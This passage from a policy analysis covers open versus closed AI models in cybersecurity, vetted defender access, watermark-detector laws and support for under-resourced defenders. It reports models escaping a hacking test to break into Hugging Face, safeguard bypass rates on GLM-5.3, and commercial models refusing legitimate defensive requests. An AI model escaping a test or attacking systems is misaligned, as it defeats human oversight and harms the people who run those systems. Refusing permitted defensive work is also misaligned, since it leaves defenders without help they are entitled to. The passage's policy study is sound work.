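$$L(t)=t-\min\{s: C(s)\ge O(t)\}$$

where O(t) is the best score of any open model up to date t, and C(s) is the best score of any public closed model up to an earlier date s. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, it was only 64 days.

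Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model then was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

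The two figures differ partly because of timing. Epoch made its estimate two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By the same comparison, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when it came out in August.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the type of test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks,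 found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so public tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the July figure showed the gap narrowing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests the gap has since stayed about the same, because Kimi's weights came out roughly five months after Mythos 5. For models in general, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

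Limiting access to a cyber model therefore probably gives defenders a lead of three to seven months, which is less than Anthropic hoped for. In June it did not expect many other companies to have comparable models before December. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. If so, the first members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, had a lead of less than five months, and those who joined in June had less than three. Epoch's index is slightly more favourable to the programme, since it puts Mythos Preview at 165, still ahead of GLM-5.3.

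Anthropic's researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but others have found the same weakness in the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

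Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded as early as June that companies could no longer keep these abilities from malicious people. That is nearly true of Mythos Preview's abilities, but by October the best closed models had scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index. Attackers eventually get each ability, but defenders with access to the newest closed models can stay ahead as long as those models keep improving.

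### Saxe's argument

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that limits on closed models mostly stop defenders, because attackers can use open models that are only a few months behind. Attackers can remove an open model's safety training and train it further for hacking, which may make it more useful to them than a closed model. They are also unlikely to rely on closed models, because the companies that run those models employ teams to watch for abuse and block it. Saxe would therefore make the strongest cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse.

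He also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so a better tool helps them less.

The argument works best for attackers who can get what they need from an open model. An attacker who needs the few extra months of ability that a closed model offers might still risk using one, perhaps through a stolen account. Saxe cites threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to show that AI has so far mostly improved existing tactics. Some of those reports presumably describe people who misused the companies' own services, which would mean monitoring does not deter everyone.

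Saxe wants companies to keep monitoring their users, so he disagrees with the vetted programmes mainly about whether vetting should come before access. His policy would give people access first and withdraw it if they misuse it, while Anthropic and OpenAI vet people before giving them access. The difference matters most for requests that cause harm immediately, because banning someone who has used a model to write an exploit doesn't take the exploit away from them.

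### What a short lead is worth

Even a lead of a few months helps defenders who fix flaws in that time. Anthropic says that members of its Glasswing programme used their lead to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the company's own count of flaws found, and far fewer may have been repaired.

Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped coin the term "differential access", warn in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that defenders can easily waste a head start. Software makers, and then their customers, have to test each patch in case it breaks something. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

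A simplified calculation shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose that an organisation repairs half of its known flaws in h months, half of the rest in the next h months, and so on. After a lead of L months, the share still unrepaired is

$$2^{-L/h}$$

The table uses invented repair times and leads of three and seven months.

| Time to repair half the flaws | Unrepaired after 3 months | Unrepaired after 7 months |
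|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 1% |
| 3 months | 50% | 20% |
| 6 months | 71% | 45% |
| 12 months | 84% | 67% |

An organisation in the first row gets most of the benefit from either lead. One in the last row would still have two-thirds of its flaws after seven months, so help with repairs would do more for it than a longer restriction.

Publishing a security fix can also help attackers before the fix reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in the Firefox browser from fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet shipped. The model then built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Someone who just opened the attacker's web page could lose files and saved passwords. A software maker that uses AI to find flaws faster therefore also needs to ship its fixes faster,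 or it may give attackers more unshipped fixes to work from.

### Whom the vetted programmes admit

Ee and Kraprayoon observe that the first Glasswing members were mostly large American firms. Starting with such firms makes sense because a repair in Apple's or Google's software protects people who never use the model, and the two researchers' own earlier plan also started there. But hospitals, utilities and port authorities run critical systems too, and they often spend too little on security and have to compete with banks for staff. Many have escaped serious harm partly because skilled human attackers were scarce, and AI may change that by making attacks cheaper.

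The criticism of the membership is now partly out of date. Anthropic widened the membership six days before the article appeared, and both companies have since opened tiers that small organisations can apply to join.

Ee and Kraprayoon also complained that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. OpenAI later promised subsidies and technical help, which partly answers the complaint but does not show how many water companies are safer. The market may not help much either, because security vendors have little reason to build products for small organisations with varied needs and little money.

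### Refusals that stop defenders

Defenders who have not passed a check have to use models that may mistake them for attackers. In the Hugging Face incident mentioned earlier, an autonomous AI system attacked the company in July 2026. Fortune (2026) describes the attack as among the first known cases of its kind. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted a model to analyse the records of the attack, which meant submitting large amounts of the attacker's commands and code. The leading commercial models blocked these requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2. The company says they did in hours what would usually take days.

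Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, and it did not name the models that refused, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. But if its account is right, the safeguards removed the company's advantage over the attacker, because it had to defend itself with a model that any attacker could download.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides similar evidence from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. In the 2,390 prompts it analyses, models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained words attackers also use. The competition's organisers had authorised the work, so the researchers did not have to guess what the students intended.

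Refusals can hinder defenders and still miss attackers who disguise their purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private program for common flaws, which could be a routine check or the first step of a break-in. The paper proposes that developers rate each kind of request on five properties:

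- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for it
- how technically complex it is

Hugging Face's request would probably have rated high on both harm and benefit, so a rule based on content alone might not have settled it. Vetting can settle such requests because it also considers who is asking. But even the quickest check can take days, so an organisation needs to apply before an attack begins.

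### Permission and capacity

Nobody needs permission to use adversarial training, but few organisations can afford it for a large model. In ordinary training, a program runs a batch of examples through the network once to get answers, and once in reverse to find out how to adjust the parameters. Adversarial training first repeats this pair of runs, often ten times, to find the attacked inputs, and then needs one more pair to adjust the parameters. With K inner steps,

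$$\frac{\text{computation for adversarial training}}{\text{computation for ordinary training}}\approx K+1$$

so ten steps mean about eleven times as much computation. Training that costs $2,000 in rented computing would cost about $22,000. A team that wanted to compare five settings would pay $110,000 instead of $10,000.

Even with large budgets, defenders have achieved limited protection. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified 74% of small colour photographs under attack. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% on the same collection in 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that, with more computing and data, accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%.

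Meta-SecAlign, the open model that resists prompt injection, was much cheaper to train because its developers picked the planted instructions at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones. Running and testing such a model costs far more than training it. The table assumes that a high-end processor rents for $3 an hour and a skilled tester charges $100 an hour.

| Task | Amount of work | Cost at the assumed prices |
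|---|---|---|
| Train the 70-billion-parameter version | 7 hours on 8 processors | $168 |
| Run it continuously for a year | 4 processors | About $105,000 |
| Test it for as long as testers spent on Anthropic's newer classifiers | 1,700 hours | $170,000 |

A hospital that downloads the finished weights avoids the cost of training the model but still has to pay to run and test it. It could reduce those costs by using the 8-billion-parameter version, which is cheaper to run, or by testing less and accepting more risk.

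AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it compared. At those prices, the main problem for a small water company that wants to check its network with AI is likely to be finding someone who can set up the test safely and fix the weaknesses it finds.

Staff also need to know which defences interfere with one another. Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined methods of proving who owns a model or its data with adversarial training and with differential privacy, and found that several of the pairs conflicted. For example, an owner can make a model recognisable by training it to give odd answers to a few chosen inputs, but differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any few examples. A firm that used both without testing them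 together might not discover until it went to court that it could no longer prove its model had been stolen.

There is little evidence on how many organisations protect their models. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The sample was small, and the share may be quite different now because the interviews predate today's chatbots and agents and many of the open tools described earlier.

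Even organisations with money and staff cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post by Dave Chismon for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), builds on the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker mainly needs to know whether an exploit works and how to avoid detection, while a defender also needs other people to agree.

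Suppose an AI agent finds a flaw in a hospital's records server and must restart it to install a patch. Someone has to decide whether doctors can manage without the records for an hour, and who is responsible if the server fails to restart. An attacker's agent can crash the same server without anyone's permission. Ee and Kraprayoon add that a regulated hospital or utility needs people and procedures to supervise a new tool, and these take time to put in place. Such organizations will therefore spend some of the three to seven months preparing to use the model.

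### What evidence would settle the dispute

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, treats the release of GLM-5.3 as a test of the case for restricting access. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public sign of harm and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open model in April. A wave of reports of serious flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits that he is nervous about it. He still expects faster growth in attacks rather than a sudden jump, and notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

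The number of reported flaws cannot show who is right, because it rises both when defenders find and repair more flaws and when attackers exploit more. It would help to know how often flaws were first found through defenders' scans and how often through attacks. Investigators could also record which model the attackers used, when they can tell. Saxe's case would be stronger if attackers rarely used closed models and attacks did not increase when companies widened access. The case for limits would be stronger if a new kind of attack became common soon after an open model could carry it out, since that would suggest attackers had been waiting for the ability.

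Much of the evidence about defenders is available only to the companies. Anthropic could publish how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities had been repaired by the time GLM-5.3 came out, and how many of those repairs had reached most users by then. Anthropic and OpenAI could report the size, sector and country of the organisations that apply to their programmes, how many they reject, and how often their models still refuse members' legitimate requests.

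Measuring whether access makes an organisation safer is harder. The companies chose many members for their importance or skill, so comparing members with non-members would be misleading. A programme with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many serious break-ins those admitted and those turned away suffered over the following months.

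## Laws and policy proposals on who gets defensive tools

Companies have set most of the access rules described so far and can change them when they like. Governments have begun to write rules too, and have gone furthest with detectors for AI-generated content, where companies in the European Union and California have had legal duties since August 2026. The rules on surveillance, outside testing and help for poorer defenders are a mix of older law, company programmes and proposals.

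### Detectors in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the pictures, video, audio and text those systems produce, and to make this output detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on August 2, 2026, for new systems, and systems already on the market had until December 2. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Organisations that use these systems to publish content have separate disclosure duties (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*).

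Article 50(2) does not specify who must be able to check for the marks. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission describes signing as voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

Signatory companies promise to provide a free detector for content from their own systems. They can provide it as a published specification, a downloadable program or an online service. The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users and high running costs may charge people who make very many requests. Even then, it must give regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups unlimited free checks.

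Unlimited checks would let a researcher measure a detector's error rate, which is difficult under the terms of Google's public portal. But it would also be important to verify who is a researcher, because a forger who passed as one could query the detector without limit.

The code permits limits on access to detectors for security and, for ordinary text only, because results are less reliable. Companies must protect a detector if uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark, and the code encourages them to limit how fast people can send requests. Because watermarks are less reliable in ordinary text and a wrong result could mislead people, a company may reserve its text detector for verified experts with a legitimate need, but only until more reliable methods become standard.

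Anthropic restricts its text detector in this way, and its list of eligible groups closely follows the code's. The exception applies only to the extent that the results are unreliable. Long texts give stronger evidence than short ones, so a student accused over a long essay could argue that she should have access too.

Some of the code's smaller provisions may matter just as much to her. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a digitally signed, time-stamped copy of the result, which would help her prove what the detector reported. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still read old marks. This rule protects people who need to check old material, but if the old key leaks, it also helps anyone who uses that key to forge marks.

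A newspaper with a suspicious picture may still have to try one company's detector after another. By February 2, 2027, signatories to the code must make their watermark detectors work together, using a standard way of passing on requests, a shared detector or a public "signpost" in the content showing which detector to use. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark for pictures, video and audio, but the final code makes this only one of several options.

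The law also affects people outside Europe, because Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide. A charity in Kenya receives marked text, but Anthropic's list of groups eligible for the detector mentions only civil society groups in the EU. Text from six of the older Claude models may lack a reliable watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

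### Detectors in California and China

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, requires a free public detector for AI-generated pictures, video and audio, but not text. Users must be able to upload a file, give a link or call the detector from their own software. The last option matters to a small social network that cannot check pictures by hand. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the law's start from January 2026 to August 2, 2026.

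The 2024 text lets a company impose "reasonable limitations on access" to deal with "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of its AI system. A general fear that people will forge watermarks might not count as a demonstrable risk. People could also disagree about whether a forged watermark endangers the system that generates the pictures or only the company's reputation.

California amended its AI Transparency Act again within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, which took effect when it was enacted on September 30, rewrote the detection duties. It also removed the exemption for systems with a million monthly users or fewer, so a two-person company with a public image generator may now have to comply. The August version of the bill, described in TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*,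 replaced the detector with a "disclosure verification tool" and let companies rely on tools made by others. This would make compliance cheaper for small companies and create a market for the tools.

Starting January 1, 2027, AB 853 will also require large online platforms to check what people post for provenance data (information about a file's origin) and show users what they find. This would save readers from checking each picture themselves. The duty applies only to data that follows widely adopted specifications from a standards body, so it probably covers C2PA notes better than a company's private watermark.

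From the same day, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly provide a generator that leaves out the required marks. That rule applies to open-weight models when they are offered for download, but not once they are on a user's computer.

According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), only public authorities can enforce the California law, so someone harmed by an unmarked fake cannot sue under it. The authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasted a year could cost about $1.8 million.

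China's labelling measures took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025. They require providers to add visible labels to much AI-generated content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Online platforms must read the metadata, label posts accordingly, and flag other posts they suspect are AI-generated. The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so. They do not require a detector for the public, so readers depend on the platform's label.

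| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older systems | August 2, 2026; rewritten September 30 | September 1, 2025 |
| Text covered? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Free public detector? | Promised by companies that sign the code | Required by the 2024 Act for the company's own content; SB 1000 rewrote the duty | Not required |
| Limits on access | For security; text detectors may be for verified experts only | For "demonstrable risks", in the 2024 text | Platforms do the checking |

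### Refusing to help surveillance

More access to defensive tools is the wrong remedy if the user is a government that wants to identify protesters. For such cases, Albert and colleagues adapted their proposals from efforts to restrain commercial spyware, which authoritarian governments have used against activists and civil society groups.

Under these proposals, vendors of machine learning systems would follow the UN's principles on business and human rights, which include due diligence, or investigating in advance whom a sale might harm. They would refuse customers with poor human rights records. They also would not help a client secure a system against attack if doing so threatened people's rights, for example when an authoritarian government uses face recognition on protesters. Their products would log how clients used them and any attacks against them, and might disable themselves on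 detecting misuse.

These recommendations have no legal force, and Albert and colleagues doubted them too. They wrote that experience with spyware had shown how hard it is to overcome systematic abuse through voluntary practices.

Due diligence and refusals look the most workable because a vendor usually knows who its customers are. However, a police force that one vendor refuses can try another. The ban on hardening is harder to apply because a vendor that trains a better face recognition model for all its customers will often make patterned glasses less effective, even if no customer asked for it. The ban could more easily cover work for one client, such as testing a police force's cameras against the disguises seen at a recent protest.

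Logging attacks on a face recognition system could even harm protesters, because the log would include their disguises, and someone could use those to train a model to see through them. The vendor would have to keep the log from its own client. Automatic shutdown works only while the vendor controls the software. Someone who downloads a free toolkit, such as Baidu's, can delete the shutdown feature.

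Binding laws regulate surveillance more than the defences that protect surveillance systems. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and has restricted police use of live face recognition in public places. EU export rules from 2021 let governments require a licence to export some surveillance technology that a foreign buyer may use for repression, but the rules do not stop a European company from hardening a system for its own country's police.

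### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls can require sellers to refuse some customers, but an earlier attempt to use them against spyware also threatened defenders. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states to coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades a computer's protections to take data or run someone else's instructions. The controls applied to tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

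Security researchers objected that export controls also cover knowledge that defenders exchange. People who find a flaw often have to show how an attacker could exploit it before anyone will repair it, and explaining this to engineers abroad may count as an export. When the US Commerce Department published draft rules in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, because its staff discussed flaws across borders in emails and bug reports. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers won prizes for finding flaws that manufacturers could then repair.

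The United States dropped the draft and went back to negotiate. In December 2017, after defenders had waited four years, Wassenaar's members agreed to the main exemptions, which cover technical knowledge that people exchange to report flaws or respond to incidents. They also narrowed the controls on software. The controls are still in force, but the American rules that took effect in March 2022 include an exception that lets companies make many cybersecurity exports without a licence.

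An altered photograph that fools a face recognition system probably falls outside these controls, since it neither takes data nor makes the computer run new instructions. But policymakers could easily repeat the same mistake with machine learning. A control on tools that harden models would affect carmakers as well as surveillance agencies, and one on tools that fool models would affect the researchers who test them. The 2017 exemptions avoid some of this difficulty because they depend on why people exchange knowledge, and the same technique is often used for different purposes.

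### Legal protection for outside testers

The law may treat researchers who test a system without its owner's permission as attackers. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) applies the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, to several attacks. Prosecutors could argue that an image altered to fool a bank's cheque reader is "code" that damages a computer, and so are examples added to poison a model's training data, though it is unclear when an ordinary input becomes a malicious one.

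Kulynych and colleagues propose that volunteers take out and repay loans to correct a bank's model. These volunteers would be a difficult case because their loans would be real, but the purpose would be to change the model.

An auditor who reconstructs a credit model from its answers probably faces less legal risk from copyright than from the lender's terms of service. Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does. If the terms forbid reconstruction, the auditor may have broken a contract, and some courts have held in the past that breaking such terms could also violate the anti-hacking law.

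The legal risk to researchers has since fallen. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read part of the federal anti-hacking law narrowly, as a ban on entering areas of a computer that are off limits to the user. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the department can withdraw that policy, and the policy does not prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing her account. It also concerns security flaws, so it might not protect someone who tests a lender's model for racial bias.

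In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer two "safe harbours". The legal one is a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing. In 2025, Longpre and others also proposed standard flaw reports and a central body to pass them on, since an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. All of these proposals rely on voluntary action, and companies that fear embarrassment have the least reason to accept them.

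StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California laws signed in September 2026 provide for independent organisations to assess AI systems and for a state registry of AI auditors. Formal audits may reveal a great deal, but they don't give permission to uninvited testers, such as a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her website.

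Watermark researchers are somewhat better protected in Europe. Companies that sign the EU code must forbid users from removing provenance metadata, but the code makes exceptions for security audits and research. These exceptions and the free, unlimited checks give independent researchers much of what they need to test a detector.

### Help for defenders who lack money and staff

Permission to use a defensive tool is of little use to a water company with nobody to run it. Three American documents from different sources address the cost of adopting AI for cyber defence, but only two cover organisations like this in any depth.

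| | IAPS memo | OpenAI's plan and subsidies | Presidential memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Company programme | Instruction to federal agencies |
| Main beneficiaries | Local governments, critical infrastructure | Vetted defenders, including essential services | Military and intelligence agencies |
| Who pays | Government | OpenAI | Government |
| Who may gain commercially | AI developers and security firms | OpenAI and its partners | AI companies with government contracts |

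The first is *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the plan for differential access described earlier. It recommends that the government test what AI models can do, fund research, issue technical guidance, reward developers for helping important defenders, and support wider adoption, including through grants, training and technical help. The government would also publish free tools, as the National Security Agency did with Ghidra, a program for analysing software, and provide some defensive services directly.

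Direct services, such as government scans, may suit a small hospital best. A hospital that receives a grant for an AI system still has to choose, install and supervise the system. It would not need an expert to run a government scan, though someone would have to tell it how to fix what the scan found.

OpenAI published its own plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* explains that the plan would reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities partly through managed security providers, companies that look after other organisations' computers. This spares a hospital from running the model itself, but it moves much of the responsibility for oversight to the provider. A break-in at one provider could also expose many clients at once. TechInformed cites a 2026 report by the security company Guardz that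 found abuse of remote monitoring and management tools was the largest threat to the computers it covered.

The $1 billion that OpenAI promised in September has to cover defenders worldwide. The United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems, 6,000 hospitals and 13,000 school districts. If these split the whole sum equally, each would get about $14,500. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a skilled tester, that would pay one tester for 145 hours, which is less than a month of full-time work.

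OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises the $1 billion as credits for its security products, which include its coding software, Codex, so much of the help will not come as money. Credits usually cost a company less than their face value, and a hospital that has built its security work around Codex may well keep paying when they run out. The credits could still be a good bargain for a hospital with no other help, but it probably could not use them to hire someone to install patches.

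The third document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, aims to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). It does little for hospitals or water companies. AI companies stand to gain contracts, but the memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy.

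Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, supports the memorandum but argues that Washington has not solved the problem of access, since rules on authorisation, procurement and audits bind only the defenders. The article's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. Ondrejka accepts that the safeguards exist for good reason and that vetting would not stop an intruder with stolen credentials.

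The memorandum also calls for a range where the government can test AI systems for national security, but only if Congress funds it. Ondrejka wants the range to have named owners and firm deadlines. Ondrejka discloses a commercial interest as chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes AI planning software for military commands.

All three documents deal mainly with using AI to protect organisations, and much less with protecting the AI that organisations use. A hospital could get help scanning its network but still have no one to check whether a malicious instruction in an email can hijack its AI scheduling agent. The government services that IAPS recommends could include that check.
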